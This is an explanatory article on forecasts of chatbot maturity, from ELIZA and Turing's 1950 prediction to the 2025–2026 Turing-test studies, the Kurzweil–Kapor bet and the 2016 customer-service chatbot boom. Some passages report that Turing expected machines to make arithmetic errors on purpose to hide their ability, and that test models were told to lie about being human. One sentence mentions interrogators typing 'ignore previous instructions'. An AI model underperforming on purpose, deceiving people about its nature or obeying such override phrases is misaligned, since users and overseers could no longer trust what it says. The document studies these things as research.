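# Forecasts of when chatbots would mature, and how they turned out

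## What the forecasts claim and how a forecast is scored

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language, by text or voice. Programmers have written chatbots since the 1960s, and the people who build, sell or study them have often predicted when they would mature. The usual claim, though its wording varies, is that a mature chatbot, one that talks in real time and perceives emotion, is five or six years away. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted when a machine would converse convincingly, and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman has predicted that everyone will have an AI companion within five years. There were several rounds of excitement between these two forecasts. *ChatGPT and Chat History* (Grudin, 2023) describes much the same course after the program ELIZA in 1966, Apple's assistant Siri in 2011 and Facebook's assistant M in 2015, with a sensation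 at the start followed by small improvements and disappointed users.

Some of these forecasts gave dates that were too early or too late. Others can't be scored because nobody wrote down what would count as success. Sorting them requires a rough idea of how chatbots work and a fair amount of record-keeping.

### From scripted rules to language models

Historians usually count ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as the first chatbot, though the word "chatbot" dates only from the mid-1990s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Weizenbaum meant to build a platform for research into conversation between people and machines. Lane, Hay and colleagues restored the original program from a printout in his archives, and it still runs (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

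In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained the program's full mechanism, hoping that readers would be less dazzled once they saw it. The program scans a typed sentence from left to right for keywords and, if it finds several, keeps the one with the highest rank. Each keyword has templates that cut the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for building a reply from those parts. For example, one template looks for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It cuts "It seems that you hate me" into four parts, and the matching rule uses the third, "hate", to print "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would work equally well with "admire" or a nonsense word, because nothing in the program depends on meaning. When ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

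The best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can claim to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. In his account, the user supplies the understanding. For example, a patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking.

Later programs drew on more material. A.L.I.C.E., which reached the web in 2001, matched users' sentences against patterns people had written by hand. According to Grudin, Cleverbot collected a billion question-and-answer pairs from users and looked for the stored question closest to the new one.

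Most chatbots since 2022 run on large language models, which work on a different principle. The Computer History Museum compares them to a phone's predictive text on a far larger scale. A neural network, a web of numbers adjusted repeatedly during training, learns from more than a trillion words which word is likely to come next. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a network design that made very large models practical by processing text in parallel, where earlier designs processed it one word at a time. After this initial training, developers train the model further to treat a user's words as a request and fulfill it. The fundamental idea is still to predict the next word, as engineering professor David Carlson says in Duke University's *Beyond Black Mirror*.

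Chatbot replies are no longer written in advance. A language model can discuss almost any subject, but it can also produce fluent sentences that are false. Scripted chatbots improved as people wrote more rules, whereas language models generally improve with more data, so the progress of scripted chatbots was a poor basis for forecasting the progress of language models.

### What would count as success

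The common claim bundles three promises, and they need separate tests.

The promise of real-time conversation is the easiest to check, once the forecaster specifies whether the conversation is typed or spoken. Weizenbaum reported that typed exchanges with the computer need never involve "truly intolerable delays", so for typed conversation the promise came true in the 1960s. People who make it today usually mean speech. Two things can then be checked: latency, which is the delay between the end of a speaker's turn and the start of the reply, and whether the system is full-duplex, meaning it can listen while it talks so that a user can interrupt. If the forecaster gives a maximum delay, anyone with a recording can check whether the system meets it.

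Testing whether a machine can perceive emotion requires a reference to compare its guesses with. The reference could be what people report feeling or what human observers think they see. These may differ, since an angry customer can sound polite. A usable test specifies the reference, the setting and a pass mark, such as the program agreeing with people's own reports as often as their friends do. A sympathetic reply is not evidence that a program can or can't perceive emotion. The word "depressed" in a user's sentence triggered ELIZA's reply that it was sorry to hear she was depressed.

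"Mature" is harder to score, because someone must first choose what to measure. Grudin sorts chatbots into assistants such as Siri, which handle one to three exchanges on a wide range of subjects, task bots, which do a single job in three to seven exchanges, and companions, which talk about anything for tens or hundreds of exchanges. A pizza-ordering bot might count as mature if it completes 95 of 100 orders without human help, but a companion would need a quite different test. Anyone who chooses the test after the forecast date has passed can choose one that gives the verdict they want.

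Some forecasts can be checked as stated, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. Others have to be interpreted to find a testable claim. For these, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) recommend in *How We're Predicting AI* that the reader look for the most reasonable version, without exaggerating the claim to refute it or weakening it to defend it. Some forecasts are too vague even for that. McManus, a marketing manager at the emotion-software company Affectiva, passed on an advertising executive's view that the next wave of chatbots, with a grasp of context and tone, was "on the horizon". This forecast can't be scored because it has neither a date nor a criterion.

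The verdict on many forecasts depends on whether they predicted a capability, a product or widespread use. A laboratory may have a capability years before any company sells it, and a product may be on sale for years before many people use it. According to the Computer History Museum, most of the companies that built chatbots on transformers kept them private while they worked on faults and risks, until OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. A forecast about capability could have come true during that time without the public knowing. An announcement should not count as delivery, because a company may announce a product before its software can do what was promised. Facebook announced M in August 2015 as an assistant that would make purchases and book travel. It gave M to a small number of people in 2017, with human staff finishing what the software could not, and closed it in January 2018.

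The three kinds of forecast also differ in difficulty. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress that comes from work and money, from "insight", which is progress that needs a new idea. People estimate how long grind will take fairly well, at least when the project is not their own. Meeting a release date depends mostly on grind. A capability that nobody yet knows how to build may need insight, so a precise date for it deserves much less trust.

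### Dates, errors and probabilities

A forecast with a date and a resolution criterion (the observable fact that settles the matter) can be scored as met on time, met early, met late, not met, or still open. If the event has happened, the score also includes the error in years. For example, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, a review of early AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy). IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so Simon's ten-year forecast was met late, with an error of thirty years.

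Some forecasters give a probability as well, which allows a finer score. The standard one comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page paper from the US Weather Bureau. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, it is

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that fails to happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Had the event happened, the score would have been 0.01. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way, so a person who answers 50% to everything ends up at exactly 0.25, and a forecaster who does worse than that over many questions would have done better to shrug. (Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for both outcomes. It runs from 0 to 2, and on yes-or-no questions its values are double the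 modern ones.)

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believed. A little algebra shows that this one qualifies. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p. The score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the last term. The first is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

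Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about four in five happen. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by stated probability and found that it rained about half the time when the forecasters put the chance at 80% or more. They had some skill, since rain was much rarer when they gave it a low chance, but they were overconfident. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day will be well calibrated, but the forecasts won't show which days are more likely to be wet.

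Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% confidence intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. If the readers are well calibrated, about nine in ten of those intervals will contain the true answer. One executive's single date for a mature chatbot can't be checked this way, and most chatbot forecasts are like that, with no probability attached. Reading "will" as 100% would give every miss the worst possible score, which is probably harsher than the speaker deserves.

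Selective memory can distort the record of forecasts. Suppose forty people make five-year forecasts and twenty turn out right. A sceptic could list only the misses, and a publicist could cite only a client's one lucky hit. Both accounts would be true, but neither would show that half the forecasts were right. Collecting forecasts before the outcomes are known avoids this problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this as the gold standard, in which researchers pose unresolved questions, wait for the outcomes, and score every answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that worked this way. Nobody collected older forecasts like this, so the record consists of the ones journalists chose to print.

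### Minsky's "three to eight years"

The most famous short-term forecast in AI appeared in Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine. It quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. The machine's abilities would include reading Shakespeare, greasing a car, joking, fighting and holding its own in "office politics". The forecast was well specified, with a window of 1973 to 1978 and a list of abilities that an observer could check. It failed however it is interpreted. Other researchers commonly replied "give us 15 years", and that forecast had also failed by 1985. The same article reported that no program could yet converse with ease on a broad range of subjects, and that machines had trouble telling spoken words from noise.

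Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser cites two histories of the field that report Minsky wrote a rebuttal at the time, and an interview published in 1997 in which Minsky called the quotation "made up". There is also reason to distrust the reporter, Darrach. The article misspells the name of Shakey, the robot it is about, and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that Darrach never saw the demonstration the article describes. Minsky later recalled sharing the view of a colleague, John McCarthy, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. Minsky was optimistic in his own writing, and in 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

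A fair record of the forecast is therefore that *Life* attributed it to Minsky, Minsky disputed it, and it did not come true. It was also not typical. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years and 42% thought it would take more than fifty. Hardly anyone quotes the survey, while Grudin still presented the *Life* sentence as Minsky's own in 2023.

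### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala looked beyond single quotations to a collection of 257 published predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, meaning a machine whose mental abilities compare with a person's. Armstrong reduced each of these forecasts to one year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common, but about a third of the dates clustered 16 to 25 years after the forecaster wrote.

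The paper's best-known result is that experts' forecasts differed little from amateurs'. Of 62 "expert" forecasts, 21 (34%) predicted a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 (39%) "non-expert" forecasts. But the comparison rests on an error, which Armstrong and Sotala have acknowledged. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 were apparently the entries marked "expert authority", a label for how the forecaster had arrived at the date. An AI researcher who gave an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert, and several people, including Kurzweil, were counted in both groups.

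Armstrong then redid the count with people sorted by occupation, and Grace published the resulting shares. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, cleaned the collection to make the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The table shows Armstrong's shares beside median dates from that dataset. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on artificial general intelligence.

| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates over 75 years ahead | Median date, forecasts since 2000 |
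|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

AGI researchers expected general intelligence 18 years sooner than other AI researchers did. The samples are small (13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers since 2000, and only six in each remaining group), and they don't show which group is right. As of December 2026, many of the predicted dates are still in the future.

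AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey summaries and entries collected in a biased way, and added some missing forecasts, which left 65. The median on Armstrong's measure stayed at 2030. AI Impacts also found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, as one would expect if people who volunteer a date tend to have an exciting one. This finding is more useful for chatbots, because company founders and marketing departments volunteer dates as part of their work.

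Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same faults as 15 that had already failed, because the failed forecasts had much the same spread of horizons as the whole collection. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that forecasts with short horizons fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person forecast human-level AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine forecasts have failed: three ten-year, two twenty-year and one thirty-year. The failed forecasts have shorter horizons on average, even though forecasting habits never changed. If the failures in the real collection resemble the whole, then habits must have changed at some point. AI Impacts compared forecasts from before and after 2000 directly, which is a safer test, and found them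 much alike, apart from six from before 1980 that were unusually optimistic.

All of this concerns human-level AI, a more ambitious goal than a chatbot that can hear annoyance in a caller's voice, and the forecasts look further ahead. One popular explanation for why they cluster around twenty years is that such a date makes the forecaster's work sound important, and the forecaster will have retired before anyone can check it. A five-year forecast can be checked while the forecaster is still working, which provides the feedback that Armstrong and Sotala name as one of the main conditions for good expert judgement.

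## Turing's forecast of 1950 and the bet on a Turing test by 2029

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 essay for the philosophy journal *Mind*, Alan Turing made a forecast precise enough for others to check. He predicted that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ play what he called the imitation game. It would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. In other words, by about 2000 a machine would fool interrogators at least 30% of the time.

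In the same paragraph, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He gave a date but no way to measure contradiction, so only the forecast about the game can be scored, once the rules are clear.

### How the three-party test works

The imitation game starts as a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man. They type their answers so that their voices give nothing away. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

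Researchers now usually run the test with a machine and a person of either sex:

1. An interrogator opens two typed conversations side by side, one with the person and one with the machine, without knowing which is which.
2. The interrogator asks about anything. The person and the machine each try to come across as the human, and the machine may lie.
3. When time runs out, the interrogator names one of the two as the human.
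4. The researchers repeat this with many interrogators and count how often they choose the machine. That share is the machine's win rate.

An interrogator who can't tell the difference will choose the machine as the human about half the time, so 50% is the usual pass mark. Turing forecast only 30%. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 edition of Turing's work, interprets the rules to mean that the machine passes if it fools interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. Measuring that rate requires running the parlour game with a man and a woman.

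Turing expected the machine to hide its strengths. In one of his sample exchanges, a witness asked to add 34,957 to 70,764 waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. He explains later that a machine would make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. He also wanted a judge who was not an expert on machines. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) connects this with his critics' confidence that humans stood above the rest of nature, which he could challenge if an ordinary person failed to spot the machine.

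Whether Turing meant anyone to run the test is debatable. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that the game was a device for illustrating a larger argument about digital computers. But Turing also invited people to score his forecast when he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

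### A longer estimate in 1952

Turing gave a far more cautious figure in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?*, a discussion with the mathematician Max Newman and colleagues that the BBC broadcast in January 1952. When Newman brought up a contest with "no questions barred", Turing thought it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, takes this as evidence that he never predicted that a machine would pass the test around 2000.

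The two estimates are compatible if they concern different achievements. A machine that fools three people in ten for five minutes still loses most of its games. But the 1950 game also allowed questions on any subject, so the harder 1952 test presumably gave the interrogator more time or required the machine to do better. Turing didn't specify, so the 1952 estimate is much harder to score than the 1950 one.

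### The storage arrived on time

Turing measured storage capacity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which is the number of bits it can hold. The Manchester computer of his day held about 165,000 bits, so his prediction of about a billion meant roughly a six-thousandfold increase. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) points out that personal computers with about a billion bits of main memory became common around 2000.

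Turing was less accurate about how much storage the game would take. He cited estimates of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits, leaned towards the low end, and thought only a small fraction was used for the higher kinds of thinking. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the language models that eventually did well at the game, consists of about 405 billion numbers. Even at one bit per number, it would need about 400 times the storage he allowed.

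Turing thought the rest of the job was mainly programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish it, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming a simple "child" machine and then teaching it. Language models, which learn from text, are closer to this idea than to writing the whole program by hand.

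In 2000 computers had the storage Turing had forecast, but no program performed as well as he had predicted. Hugh Loebner had run an annual contest for conversational programs since 1991, and nobody had won its prize for passing the test. A program named Elbot held the record by 2009, having convinced 3 of 12 interrogators, or 25%. One more would have put it over Turing's threshold.

### Eugene Goostman

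The University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in 2014 to mark the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, and the organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. The organisers used Turing's forecast as their pass mark, so a machine only needed interrogators to identify it correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

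*The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) reproduces a conversation in which Goostman fooled the judge, largely by dodging questions. It also acknowledges that Goostman's was arguably the first claimed pass in a format close to Turing's. Copeland objected that Turing's 70% figure was a prediction about the year 2000, not the rule for passing. He also thought judges might excuse weak answers from what they took to be a foreign child. Proudfoot agrees that the program did not pass, but notes that Turing said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks", which would include posing as a foreigner.

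Copeland's first objection refutes the organisers' announcement but not Turing's forecast. If the 70% figure was only a prediction, then a program that reached it in five-minute conversations did what Turing predicted, fourteen years late. The result is weaker evidence than what came eleven years later, because it comes from a single contest and the program played a character that excused bad answers, which makes it hard to tell how much the program itself contributed.

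### The UC San Diego experiments

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, released a preprint titled *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a version with an extra experiment in May 2026, titled *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

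Most earlier tests of language models had two parties: a judge talked to one witness and decided whether it was a person. Judges had already taken GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time in that format. But a judge who calls every witness human will pass every machine in a two-party test. Jones and Bergen wanted the three-party version because it is harder for the machine, since the judge can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is human.

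The first two experiments had 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging app and up to five minutes to chat with both the human and the machine. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, because an instant paragraph would have revealed which witness was the machine. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

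The researchers tested two strong models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, in two conditions. In one, they told the model little more than that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, along with background such as recent news. In the other, they also gave it the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. They tested an older model, GPT-4o, without a persona, and included ELIZA, a scripted program from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

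| Witness | Win rate, undergraduates | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both | Reaches Turing's 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | In both groups |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | In both groups |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | Prolific only |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | Prolific only |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | In neither |
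| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | In neither |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. Its win rate was significantly above 50% in both groups, so the interrogators weren't just guessing. LLaMa's result is less clear. Jones and Bergen count it as a pass because its win rate was not significantly below 50%, but that is weaker evidence than showing that the rate was about 50%. Among the undergraduates it won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 55%, all above Turing's 30%.

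The interrogators mostly didn't ask the kind of question Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who did best typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either. Their verdicts were also more accurate when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something. Turing's idea that a machine would have to hide its abilities has held up well.

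### Twenty-five years late

Turing forecast that it would be *possible* to program a computer to play this well, so one machine under one set of instructions is enough to fulfil the forecast. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa with the persona both qualify. The runs without the persona are borderline. Their result is above 30% when the two groups are combined but slightly below it among the undergraduates, who played too few games to be sure which side of 30% it belongs on.

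If Turing's forecast was fulfilled in March 2025, when the preprint appeared, it counts as "met late", by about 25 years. The task took about 75 years, rather than the 50 Turing expected. The date could be 2024 if two-party tests count, or 2014 if Goostman counts, but the forecast was not met by 2000 on any reading.

The table also shows how low the 30% bar is. ELIZA, which does not understand language, came within three percentage points of it among the Prolific participants. Jones and Bergen found that many people had picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. A machine can now gain votes by performing worse than people expect. Turing could not have allowed for this, because in 1950 nobody had such expectations.

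### A study with no time limit

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, got almost the opposite result in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. They tried to follow the 1950 essay as literally as possible and put no limit on the length of a game. Interrogators sat in one room with two laptops, and the human witness sat in another. The researchers excluded computer science and philosophy students because Turing had wanted judges who were not experts. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.5.

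Of 37 interrogators, 36 identified it correctly, so its win rate was about 3%. The team also ran Turing's original parlour game 37 times, and only 16 interrogators (43%) picked out the man. The men therefore fooled the other 57%, which is the score a machine has to match on Copeland's reading. If that figure is applied to the San Diego results, GPT-4.5 passes at 73% and LLaMa, at 56%, is almost level with the men. The comparison is loose, because 37 games are too few to distinguish 57% from 50%.

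Temtsin and colleagues think the usual five-minute limit has made machines look better than they are. Their interrogators took about 14 minutes on average to decide which was the person and which the computer, and very few games ended within five. Jones and Bergen ran their third experiment to address this reasonable worry. They recruited another 205 people from Prolific, which brought the total across the experiments to 489, and made every game last 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona. The extra time helped people identify ELIZA, whose win rate dropped to 17%, but GPT-5 still won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%.

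So duration probably doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. Even within the Canterbury data, interrogators were not significantly more or less accurate in longer games. The model and its instructions are more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo was told to write formally, in at most two sentences, and to make frequent grammatical errors, which is an unusual way for a student to chat. The San Diego persona wrote like someone texting. That persona alone raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, so instructions can make a large difference. GPT-4o, which had no persona, also did badly in San Diego. Canterbury interrogators may also have had an advantage in talking to people from their own university, much as the San Diego undergraduates were harder to fool than strangers on Prolific. But the two studies differed in models, instructions and participants, so we can only guess how much each contributed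 to the gap.

The Canterbury result shows that one capable model with one prompt failed badly. Turing's forecast did not require every model to succeed, so the result does not reverse the verdict on it.

### Other objections to the San Diego result

Critics have argued since the 1960s that people are poor judges because they see a mind in very simple programs. ELIZA's 23% gives them some support. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators could tell ELIZA from a person most of the time, so the test was sensitive enough to detect a weak machine. They also found no consistent link between accuracy and age, knowledge of language models or experience with chatbots. But they did not recruit experts in AI or psychology, offer rewards for accuracy, or let people practise with feedback, all of which they list as future work. These omissions don't matter much for the 1950 forecast, because Turing specified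 an average interrogator.

Another objection is that the persona let the models win through a trick of style. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, ELIZA included, and that a trick can't be enough when the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. Their second point is weaker because nobody had coached the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen concede in the paper that these witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The need for a persona also suggests a limit in the models. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that they can appear humanlike but are less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

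The dispute over what the test measures is older and has less to do with forecasting. Jones and Bergen conclude that it measures humanlikeness, in the sense of how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, and that this is no longer a good proxy for intelligence. Turing chose his examples from chess, arithmetic and poetry, where machines of his day were weak. Computers became good at such things long before they could pass for a person in small talk. Someone who rejects the test as a measure of intelligence can still accept that Turing's prediction came true, because he predicted only how well computers would score in the game.

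The 1952 estimate looks less accurate on the same evidence. Turing said that no machine would stand a chance with "no questions barred" before about 2052. In the 15-minute tests, whose results came out in 2026, the San Diego interrogators could ask whatever they liked and still did no better than chance. If those tests meet his condition, he was too cautious by about 26 years. If he had in mind a whole afternoon with a determined jury, the estimate is still open, and a bet made in 2002 has the best chance of settling it.

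### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The stake, $20,000 according to *Bet 1* (Kapor, 2002), goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which runs a register of long-term bets, administers the bet.

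The two men agreed on detailed rules, which they published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral member, picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three foils by text message for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A session has at least three trials. The computer and the foils may all invent their life stories.

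The computer has to satisfy two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must declare it human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two foils.

For example, a computer with ranks of 2, 3 and 4 has a median of 3. It meets the second condition if two of the foils have medians of 3 or less. In effect, it has to seem at least as human as most of the foils.

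Passing a five-minute test doesn't settle the bet. Each interview lasts two hours, compared with five minutes for a game in the first San Diego experiments and 15 minutes in the third. The committee also chooses the judges, and the rules allow it to choose people who know exactly how language models fail. Only a session under the committee's procedures counts, so no result from the San Diego experiments or from Goostman could have won the bet.

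The first condition alone is much stiffer than Turing's forecast. If a machine has probability p of fooling each judge, and the judges decide independently, its chance of fooling at least two of three is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

A machine would have a 22% chance of passing a trial at Turing's 30% rate and an 82% chance at GPT-4.5's 73%. But GPT-4.5's rate comes from five-minute games, and it might not hold over two hours or in a format where judges rate each candidate separately. The rules don't specify how many of a session's trials the computer has to pass. A machine with an 82% chance in each trial would pass three in a row only about 55% of the time, so the committee may have to set the required number, and its choice could decide the bet.

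Kurzweil has not counted weak results as a win. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he found Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he didn't think a 15-minute test was enough, and he kept to 2029. He originally argued that scientists would reverse-engineer the human brain and write programs that thought the same way. Language models came from predicting text instead, so he may turn out to be right about the date for a different reason.

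As of December 2026, the bet is still open, with three years to run. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of 524 people on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) was an 85% chance of a pass under the bet's terms. A related Metaculus question, about a long test with informed and adversarial judges, had a median forecast of April 2029. Kurzweil or any committee member can call a session early but has to find the money for it. Otherwise, the rules provide for a final session in 2029.

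## The chatbot boom of 2016 and its customer-service forecasts

Facebook announced M, the assistant in its Messenger app, in August 2015, a year after the Eugene Goostman contest. M had to complete errands such as booking a restaurant, which Apple's Siri and its rivals could not do, but it didn't need to pass for a person. According to Grudin, those assistants could play music, report the weather and set alarms, but their progress had slowed within a few years. Developers saw an opening for bots that did a single job thoroughly.

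In January 2016 Chris Messina, who invented the hashtag, predicted that the year would be the year of "conversational commerce". Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, reported that Microsoft released tools for building bots in March, Facebook opened Messenger to other companies' bots in April, and Google presented a messaging app with a built-in assistant in May. IBM and the messaging company LINE also launched bot platforms. Messenger users could soon order flowers from one bot and get the weather from another. In 2017 the platform owners reported hosting about a million bots in all.

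### The forecasts and their wording

Many of the dated forecasts came from Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology. Grudin lists four from 2016 and 2017:

- By 2020, 80% of new enterprise applications (software for organisations) would use chatbots.
- By 2021, most enterprises would treat chatbots as their most important platform, and "chatbots first" would replace the slogan "cloud first, mobile first".
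- By 2021, more than half of enterprises would spend more each year on creating bots and chatbots than on traditional mobile app development.
- By 2022, chatbots would power 85% of customer service interactions.

Gartner (2017) published the spending forecast in nearly these words on 3 October 2017. Grudin dates it to October 2016, so either Gartner repeated it a year later or Grudin has the year wrong. The other three forecasts are quoted from Grudin and may not match Gartner's wording exactly. The wording matters most for the 85% forecast, because a chatbot that "powers" an interaction might settle a complaint or only ask for an account number.

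Some of Gartner's forecasts from this period gave percentages and dates that could be checked. CIO Insight's *Gartner's Strategic Predictions for 2018 & Beyond* lists a prediction that 55% of large enterprises would have at least one working bot in 2020. In February 2018, Gartner predicted that 25% of customer service operations would use chatbots or similar virtual assistants by 2020, up from less than 2% in 2017 (Gartner, 2018).

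Some of this optimism predated M. In January 2015, Gartner (2015) forecast that only a third of customer service interactions would need a person by 2017. Knowledge at Wharton gives the 2014 share as nearly 60%. The forecast presumably counted self-service websites as well as chatbots, so figures on chatbots alone can't show whether it came true.

### Why exceptions defeated the bots

A typical task bot of the time filled in a form by asking questions. For a restaurant, it worked roughly like this:

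1. The developer listed the requests the bot could handle, such as booking a table, with sample phrasings for each.
2. When a message arrived, the software picked the request that matched it best.
3. The bot looked for the details it needed, such as the date, the time and the number of people, and asked for any that were missing.
4. It sent the completed form to the booking system and confirmed the result.

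This works as long as the form allows for what the customer wants. It has no field for a request such as a table outside "unless it rains". A human employee would ring the restaurant, but the bot might not even detect the problem. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, noted that chatbots often could not recognise when they didn't know something or had taken a wrong direction.

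Small failure rates also add up over a conversation. If each exchange succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a conversation of n exchanges succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per exchange, a seven-exchange conversation, which is long for a task bot, succeeds about 70% of the time, so about three in ten customers need a person.

Facebook hoped to need staff to finish M's tasks only temporarily. It planned to collect the exceptions they handled, understand them and then automate them too. Grudin says the plan failed because there were too many exceptions. The common ones can be worth programming, but the rest are rare and varied, and each new rule helps fewer customers than the last. Facebook gave up in January 2018, within months of M's release.

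Other companies also kept staff to back up their bots. Digital Journal's *How chatbots could change customer service over the next 5 years*, a 2017 article from Business Insider, describes how software at the cosmetics retailer Sephora identified which Messenger questions the bot could handle and passed the rest to staff. This made sense for customers but reduced the savings. Grudin recalls a business that built a bot to replace low-paid employees and was unhappy to learn that it should keep some of them, along with highly paid engineers to maintain the bot.

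### A plateau without revenue

Academic studies of assistants and task bots from 2016 to 2018 found that the software did not meet users' expectations. In Grudin's summary, people either settled for simple uses or gave up. He also cites a report that 70% of Messenger bots could not answer simple questions. Bots survived in some niches, particularly where customers had no alternative.

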